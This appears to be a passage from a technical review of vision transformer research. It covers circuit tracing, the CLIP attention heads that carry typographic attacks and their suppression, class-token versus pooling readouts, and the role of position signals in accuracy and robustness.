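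$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

If $m$ is 11 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 9 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 80%. This measure is stricter than accuracy in one respect, because a circuit can give the right label with a much smaller margin than the full model. It doesn't test what the circuit does with pictures of other classes.

A second score measures necessity. It sets the circuit's features to their median values and records how much of $m$ the model loses. A third, called causality, removes the selected features in one layer and measures how much the selected features in later layers weaken. These are the results for 1,500 ImageNet pictures:

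| Score | Supervised ViT (random circuit) | DINOv2 (random circuit) | CLIP (random circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | 94.1% (30.2%) | 85.1% (27.5%) | 82.3% (27.0%) |
| Necessity | 99.6% (78.1%) | 99.8% (90.1%) | 99.7% (84.4%) |
| Causality | 54.5% (35.6%) | 54.8% (33.9%) | 53.8% (31.1%) |

The faithfulness scores are well above those of random circuits. The necessity scores differ less clearly, since removing random features also destroys most of $m$. In DINOv2, the necessity score is 99.8%, compared with 90.1% for a random circuit. All the scores are averages over circuits of many sizes, so they don't measure how faithful a circuit is when it is small enough to read.

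### From green patches to "Granny Smith"

One such small circuit, with three features per layer, shows how a ViT-B/16 processes a picture of a Granny Smith apple. From layer 0 to layer 5, the selected features mostly respond to green. Detectors for round shapes appear at layer 6, and by layer 8 they have become detectors for round fruit. At layer 9, a feature appears that is active only for Granny Smiths. It persists to the last layer, where it dominates the decision.

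The same method can trace a single feature by replacing the class logit with that feature's strength. A detector for the upper half of a curve at layer 3 builds on a simpler curve detector at layer 2. That detector builds on a line detector at layer 1 and colour contrasts at layer 0. Researchers had already found a very similar sequence in a convolutional network. Another layer 3 feature, active on the left side of objects, receives input from features that mark particular places on the grid. Part of its input comes from the error term, so the circuit explains this feature only partly.

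An intervention provides better evidence than these readings. ImageNet pictures of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for one such picture contained a graffiti feature as well as features for containers and wheels. The researchers took circuits like this one from seven classes and removed the misleading feature from each. The model became better at distinguishing real examples of a class from pictures that show only the misleading cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Removing a feature chosen from a single picture therefore affected how the model classified many others.

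The method captures the attention and MLP layers only through gradients, so it can't show which head combined "green" with "round". It also averages over tokens, which removes location. A "green" feature with a strength of 2 on half of the patches has the same average as one with a strength of 1 on all of them, so a green apple and a faintly green background can look alike in the circuit.

### Circuits for words without a shape

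*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* proposes that the network recognizes concepts with no colour or shape of their own, such as "angry", through concrete stand-ins such as fire or an upset face. The researchers used transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate the MLP layers, to trace circuits in CLIP and DINOv2 as the models processed simple icons. Perceptual features such as colours and shapes dominated the early layers, while object-like and abstract features became more common in later layers.

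They tested the circuits in two ways. First, they added noise to the features on the most important paths, which lowered the model's confidence in the correct word. Disturbing features that carried half of the measured influence cut its probability to less than a seventh at the second-highest noise level, while noise on a matched random set had almost no effect. Second, they kept only the circuit and then restored features from outside it. Restoring about 3–4% of the outside features, chosen by how active they were, nearly brought back the original logit. So the circuit is important but not quite sufficient by itself.

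The tests are causal evidence for the selected paths but not for their labels. A language model listed what each icon showed, and the researchers named each feature by how well its activity matched these lists. A feature labelled "fire" might therefore respond to the colour orange. The labels are evidently better than chance, since human judges found a recognizable relation to the target word in 74.6% of the important links on which they agreed, compared with 22.9% for mismatched words.

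CLIP processed icons that consisted mainly of the written word by a different route, from perceptual features to text features. This tendency was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

### The heads that read text in CLIP

CLIP can read text in pictures, so a wrong word written on a picture can override what the picture shows. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry such words to the class token. They first trained probes on the class token of five OpenCLIP models, using pictures with a wrong label written on them. Information about the object built up gradually over the layers. The written word was hard to recover in the first half of the network and much easier in the second, and by the end the probes could decode it with over 99% accuracy.

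To find the heads responsible, they scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to patches that fell on text. If the class token gives 0.5 of its attention in a head to itself, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.2 to other patches, the head's score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. In ViT-B, the heads with exceptionally high scores were all in the second half of the model, and the written word became easy to decode only after those heads.

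Hufe and colleagues then went through the heads from the highest score down, removing only what each head writes to the class token. They kept a head in the circuit if removing it improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one point or ten heads in a row had failed to help. The circuits contained at most 10.1% of the heads.

The search selects heads for their effect on misleading text, so accuracy should improve on pictures like those used in the search. The results on three separate sets of real photographs with misleading text are more informative. Accuracy on those sets rose by 9.4 to 31.1 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly changed by less than a point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, in recognizing aircraft types.

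Another experiment varied these heads' attention instead of removing their output. The head with the highest score in ViT-B attends more to the class token when there is no text, so the class token acts as an attention sink. Shifting more attention to the class token made the attacks less effective, and shifting it to the patches made them more effective. Because the effect works in both directions, ordinary damage to the network is unlikely to explain it.

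Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without class labels. One of their criteria is that a text feature is active on pictures that have little in common except writing. Suppressing these heads raised average accuracy across five models from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of attacked photographs, compared with a reported 70.7% for the method of Hufe and colleagues. On another set, that method scored slightly higher, at 72.2% against 70.9%.

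The new method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.0 point. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.2 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong, but this also removed some of the protection. On the first set, accuracy fell back from 82.4% to 76.8%.

### Suppressing the text circuit

Żukowska and colleagues also applied Vi-CD to this problem, reversing the roles of the two pictures. The version with the misleading word served as the original and the one without it as the copy, so the circuit contained the edges that carry the attack. For each component in the circuit, they computed the average direction $v$ in which text changes its output. They then removed part of that direction from new outputs $h$:

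$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

For $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, $c$ is 3, so a strength $\alpha$ of 1 leaves $(0, 4)$. An output that points away from the text direction stays as it is.

The table shows the average results for 13 attack words on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, before and after this change:

| Placement of the text | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
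| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ at which attack success falls by 90%, so the size of that drop is not a finding. The useful results are the intervention's drawbacks, which were small except for text along the border, and the comparison with other edges. Intervening on random edges reduced attack success much less. Intervening on edges outside the circuit hardly reduced it, and sometimes raised it when the intervention was strong.

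Changing only the edges into early layers weakened the attacks considerably. This seems to conflict with Hufe and colleagues' finding that the responsible heads lie in the second half of the model, but their method changes only what reaches the class token, while Vi-CD changes all tokens. The early layers probably start processing the writing in the patch tokens, and the later heads then carry the result to the class token.

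This difference matters for vision-language models that read the patch tokens directly. Hufe and colleagues point out that their method leaves the text in those tokens, so it may protect CLIP's own classification but not a language model that uses CLIP as its encoder.

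## What classification loses without a class token or position signal

Cutting an edge or switching off a head shows what a trained vision transformer depends on. But a model trained without that part might find another solution, so researchers test whether the part is necessary by retraining the model from scratch without it.

Removing the position signal from a trained network can reduce accuracy far more than training without one. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all the rotations in a trained rotary ViT-B, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.6% to 38.8%. Networks trained without a position signal usually score only a few points below those trained with one.

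### Pooling in place of the class token

A network without a class token needs another way to turn its patch tokens $z_i$ into one vector for the classifier. The two usual ways are average pooling and attention pooling:

$$y_{avg} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i, \qquad y_{att} = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Average pooling gives each of the 196 patches the same weight. Attention pooling computes the weights $a_i$ from the tokens, using one attention layer added after the last block. A class token also uses attention to collect information from the patches, but it does so in every block, where the patches can also attend to it.

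When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried average pooling instead of a class token, it performed very poorly. They traced the gap to the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. With a suitable learning rate for each, the two designs worked about equally well. Any later comparison that uses the same training settings for both could produce the same misleading gap.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) also found similar results for the class token, average pooling and attention pooling. It dropped the token to save memory, because the hardware padded the number of tokens to a multiple of 128. A ViT with 14-pixel patches has 256 patches, which need no padding, but adding the class token raises the padded number to 384, or 50% more.

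Five other studies report numbers. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced MoCo v3, which learns without labels by matching two crops of the same picture. *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021) compared DeiT-tiny with CPVT, a model that computes its position signal from the patches instead of looking it up in a table. In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (2022), Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov improved the training recipe of an ordinary supervised model. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) tries to improve segmentation, and *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a self-supervised method called SOP.

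| Network | Class token | Average pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B, linear probe | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| DeiT-tiny | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| CPVT-Ti | 73.4% | 74.9% |
| Beyer and colleagues, ViT-S/16, 90 epochs | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Beyer and colleagues, ViT-S/16, 300 epochs | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, Tiny | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, Base | 81.0% | 81.8% |
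| SOP, nearest neighbours | 70.0% | 67.8% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training pictures. The last row labels each picture by the most similar training pictures, without training a classifier.)

A supervised classifier loses nothing without a class token and often gains a little. I would not read much into the exact size of the gain, because Beyer and colleagues changed one choice at a time in a recipe built around pooling. Part of the 1.5 to 1.8 points they report may reflect a learning rate that suits pooling better.

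Details such as layer normalization can matter more than the choice between a class token and pooling. The pooled MoCo v3 scored 76.3% without the final layer normalization, but 69.7% with normalization before the averaging.

The CPVT study attributes its gain to translation invariance. If an object moves by a whole number of patches, the average of the patch tokens stays the same, provided that the position signal moves with the content. By this account, DeiT gains less because its fixed position vectors already break the invariance. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that a class token can become translation-invariant through training. But translation invariance can't be the whole explanation, because a class token's output doesn't depend on the order of the patches either. If the patch vectors carry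 no absolute position, moving the object leaves that output unchanged too.

Pooling also changes what the patches learn. Every patch token has the same weight in the average, so the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ pushes all of them in the same direction:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_{avg}}.$$

When a model uses pooling instead of a class token, training pushes the patches of sky in a picture of a bird towards "bird" as strongly as the patches that show the bird. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* argues that this harms segmentation, but its results only partly support this. Replacing the class token with pooling lowered the Base model's ADE20K segmentation score from 28.4 to 28.0 but raised the Tiny model's from 17.3 to 19.7. With a class token, the patch tokens of the last block get no push at all, which may be worse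 for a small model.

A third readout in the same study keeps the class token but adds one attention step with no learned weights just before the classifier. It beat both alternatives, scoring 73.7% and 82.2% on ImageNet and 21.6 and 29.9 on segmentation.

### Why some recent encoders keep the token

Among current encoders, DINOv3 has a class token and registers, while SigLIP has no class token. The supervised comparisons give little reason to keep a class token. The last row of the table does give one, because SOP lost 2.2 points when it learned its global features from averaged patches.

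A likely reason is that self-supervised models of this kind are trained with two losses, one that trains a vector to describe the whole picture and one that trains each patch token to describe its own patch. A class token lets the two losses act on different vectors, whereas with average pooling both act on the patch tokens, and the first loss pushes them all towards the same summary. I infer this from how the losses work, and a single comparison with one method is weak evidence for it. Marouani and colleagues improved segmentation by giving the class token separate weights, which is consistent with the idea that a network benefits from keeping the two tasks separate.

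### Training without a position signal

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on patches with no position information and compared it with three kinds of position signal. They fitted a linear classifier to five pictures per ImageNet class:

| Position signal | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.4% |
| One learned vector per patch | 64.2% |
| Separate learned vectors for row and column | 64.0% |
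| Relative | 64.0% |

In the relative version, each query also scores a learned vector for the offset between the two patches, and the network adds this score to the ordinary one. (Offsets count steps in reading order, not rows and columns.)

Adding a position signal raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and the type of encoding makes little difference. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a 14 by 14 grid of patches is small enough for a model to learn its layout with any encoding. The later success of rotary encoding suggests that the choice can matter more, at least when a model trains from scratch on less data.

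The next table adds more recent retraining experiments. Chou, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *ViT Registers and Fractal ViT*, trained on all of ImageNet, while Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Active Spatial Guidance*, used 100 of its classes, as Mannes did. (This is not the Liu who studied CLIP's text heads.)

| Network | None | Learned | Sinusoidal | Rotary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B, linear probe | 74.9% | 76.1% | 76.5% | – |
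| Chou and colleagues, ViT-S/16 | 72.9% | 76.6% | 77.7% | – |
| *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, Tiny | 69.4% | 72.4% | – | – |
| *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, Base | 79.4% | 81.0% | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, ViT-B, 100 classes | 63.6% | 66.0% | – | 68.1% |
| Mannes, 22 million parameters, 100 classes | 56.8% | 64.1% | 65.7% | 69.0% |

Removing the position signal lowers accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 points in MoCo v3 to 12.2 points in Mannes's rotary networks, so position matters little under some training recipes but a lot under others. Mannes trained small networks for 60 epochs on a small dataset, and Candogan and colleagues found that a spatial preference helps most when data are scarce. But Liu and colleagues saw a much smaller loss with the same number of classes, so the amount of data isn't the only factor.

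The MoCo v3 paper concludes from its small loss in accuracy without a position signal that the model can learn good features from an unordered set of patches, and that it probably makes poor use of position when it has it. The second conclusion seems right to me, and it means that retraining experiments may understate how much position could help, because they measure only how much a network gained from it under a given training recipe.

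### Other sources of layout

Some networks lose almost no accuracy without position embeddings because their attention favours nearby patches. The attention mask of Candogan and colleagues brought DeiT-B to 81.9% with position embeddings and 81.5% without them, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary DeiT-B. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* adds a similar bias to the attention scores, and its full Base model reached 82.3% with position embeddings and 82.2% without. Both methods still give the network information about which patches are close together, so these results don't show that a classifier can do without layout.

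Chou and colleagues tested a weaker position signal by adding 16 "summary tokens", each of which exchanged information with only one 4-by-4 block of patches. This indicates which patches belong to the same block, but not how they are arranged within it. Without any other position signal, accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 72.9% for a network with 16 ordinary registers.

Liu and colleagues put position in the training target instead of the input. Their network gets no position signal, but during training a small extra network has to predict each patch's row and column from its final token:

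$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{position}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. After training, the extra network is discarded, and the classifier runs on an unordered set of patches.

The task is possible because the content of the patches gives clues about where they belong. If a horizontal line runs off the right edge of one patch, the patch that continues it is probably the next one to the right, and sky tends to be at the top of an image. With this training, the ViT-B reached 72.3%, which is 8.6 points higher than without any help and 4.2 points higher than with rotary encoding.

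This is good evidence that the patches contain useful layout information that ordinary training leaves unused, but weaker evidence that inferring position is better than receiving it. Solving the jigsaw forces the network to learn how neighbouring patches fit together, which could improve its features even if knowing the positions were of no use. A network that receives the positions can solve the jigsaw without using the image content, so it would not get the same benefit.

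The inferred layout also doesn't transfer perfectly to other picture sizes. At 416 pixels, the network trained only on 224-pixel pictures scored 70.0%, about the same as one with rotary encoding. When Liu and colleagues trained on a mix of three sizes, the network scored 77.4%, compared with 70.8% for rotary encoding with the same mix.

### Shuffled patches

Another way to remove layout is to cut the image into pieces and shuffle them. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) did this with grids of different sizes and found that DeiT models kept their accuracy better than convolutional networks. Accuracy was highest when the pieces matched the model's patches, because shuffling then changes only the patches' positions. Other grids also cut through the patches and damage their content. A ViT trained without position encoding performed reasonably well and was less sensitive to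 shuffling than one trained with it.

The paper concludes that position encoding is not absolutely crucial for classification, but this conflates two questions. Even if one network can learn to classify without position signals, another that was trained with them can depend on them heavily.

The trained models of Mannes and colleagues relied heavily on position, since they kept only 23–30% accuracy when their position vectors were reassigned. Shuffling the position vectors is equivalent to shuffling whole patches, as *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) points out.

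A network without position signals loses no accuracy in this test, so the position-free Base model in the table would still score 79.4% on scrambled photographs. It would easily beat a model there that had learned where patches belong.

Shuffling patches leaves a lot of spatial structure intact, since each patch is a small picture of 16 by 16 pixels. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) destroyed this structure too, by swapping pixels before cutting the picture into patches, with the same swaps for every training and test picture. After 25,000 swaps, enough to move nearly all of the 50,176 pixels, a ViT-B reached only 57.2% on ImageNet. Swapping position embeddings had a much smaller effect. Much of the spatial information a ViT uses therefore seems to lie inside the patches, where removing the position signal doesn't affect it.

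### Robustness to blur and compression

Accuracy on clean photographs may understate what position is good for. The 2021 robustness study found that when a ViT trains on shuffled patches, the features it learns are useful on ordinary pictures but not robust. Mannes measured robustness with a *fragility score*,

$$FS = 1 - \frac{A_{shift}}{A_{normal}},$$

where $A_{normal}$ is accuracy on clean pictures and $A_{shift}$ is accuracy on altered ones. A network that falls from 60% to 45% has a fragility of 0.25, because it has lost a quarter of its correct answers.

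Mannes altered the pictures in two ways. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels removes fine detail. JPEG compression at quality 5 is much harsher, and it destroys most texture and adds visible blocks but keeps the rough layout. These are averages over four networks per variant:

| Position signal | Clean accuracy | Fragility, blur | Fragility, JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 64.1% | 0.184 | 0.435 |
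| Sinusoidal | 65.7% | 0.208 | 0.435 |
| Rotary | 69.0% | 0.147 | 0.299 |
| None | 56.8% | 0.298 | 0.646 |
| Inconsistent | 56.0% | 0.243 | 0.630 |

("Inconsistent" stands for the networks whose patches Mannes reshuffled at every training step.)

Under JPEG compression, the rotary networks still classify about 48% of pictures correctly, while those without a position signal classify about 20% correctly. This gap of 28 points is up from 12 on clean pictures. Networks with inconsistent position vectors do about as badly as those with none. Mannes concludes that robustness depends on a stable link between vectors and places, and that the type of encoding matters less. Still, rotary and learned encoding differ by 0.136 under JPEG compression, which is too much to ignore.

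This conclusion also doesn't fully explain the blur results. Networks with an inconsistent signal were less fragile than those with none (0.243 against 0.298), although neither had a stable link. Perhaps the changing vectors acted as noise during training, making the networks less sensitive to small disturbances. Mannes also suspects that position signals have other effects on learning.

The evidence is mostly correlational. The variants with a stable signal were also more accurate, and they could differ in other ways that affect robustness, such as how much they rely on texture. The closest thing to an intervention is shrinking the learned position vectors in trained networks. JPEG fragility rose from 0.434 at full size to 0.598 at half size and 0.652 at a tenth, about the level of the networks trained without vectors. But this edit doesn't affect spatial structure alone, and all the networks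 are small. Mannes makes no claim about other changes, such as rotated pictures or deliberate attacks.

### Why removal costs more than retraining

The most plausible explanation is that a finished network's later layers were trained on inputs that include the position signal and can't handle inputs without it, while a network trained without the signal adapts its layers and can infer part of the layout from what the patches show.

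A single MLP unit illustrates the first part. Suppose it responds when its input exceeds 4. An eye contributes 3, and a position in the upper half of the picture contributes 2, so the unit detects eyes in the upper half. Without the position signal, an eye contributes only 3, so the unit never responds. Retraining can lower the threshold to 2. The unit then detects eyes anywhere and loses only the ability to ignore those in the lower half.

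This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that removing the position signal from some trained models makes the patches almost indistinguishable. Later layers then receive almost the same vector from every patch, which never happened in training.

One way to test this explanation is to take the rotary ViT-B that fell to 38.8% accuracy and briefly continue training it without rotations. If its layers only need to adapt, most of the lost accuracy should return quickly. If recovery took as long as training from scratch, the explanation would look doubtful, because the network's features themselves would depend on position, not only the way later layers use them.

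For the second part, about inferring the layout, a serious alternative explanation is that a retrained network does well because ImageNet images can usually be classified without any layout beyond a single patch. BagNet-33, which can't relate distant parts of a picture, gets 61.3% right. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a network can infer layout when it is trained to do so, but not that it does so in ordinary training.

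One could test the two explanations by blanking out a thin rim around every patch, so that lines and textures no longer continue from one patch to the next. A network that infers layout from content should then lose more accuracy than one that receives position directly. Equal losses would count against inferred layout. Mannes's fragility scores show the predicted difference for JPEG compression, but compression also destroys the texture inside the patches, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.
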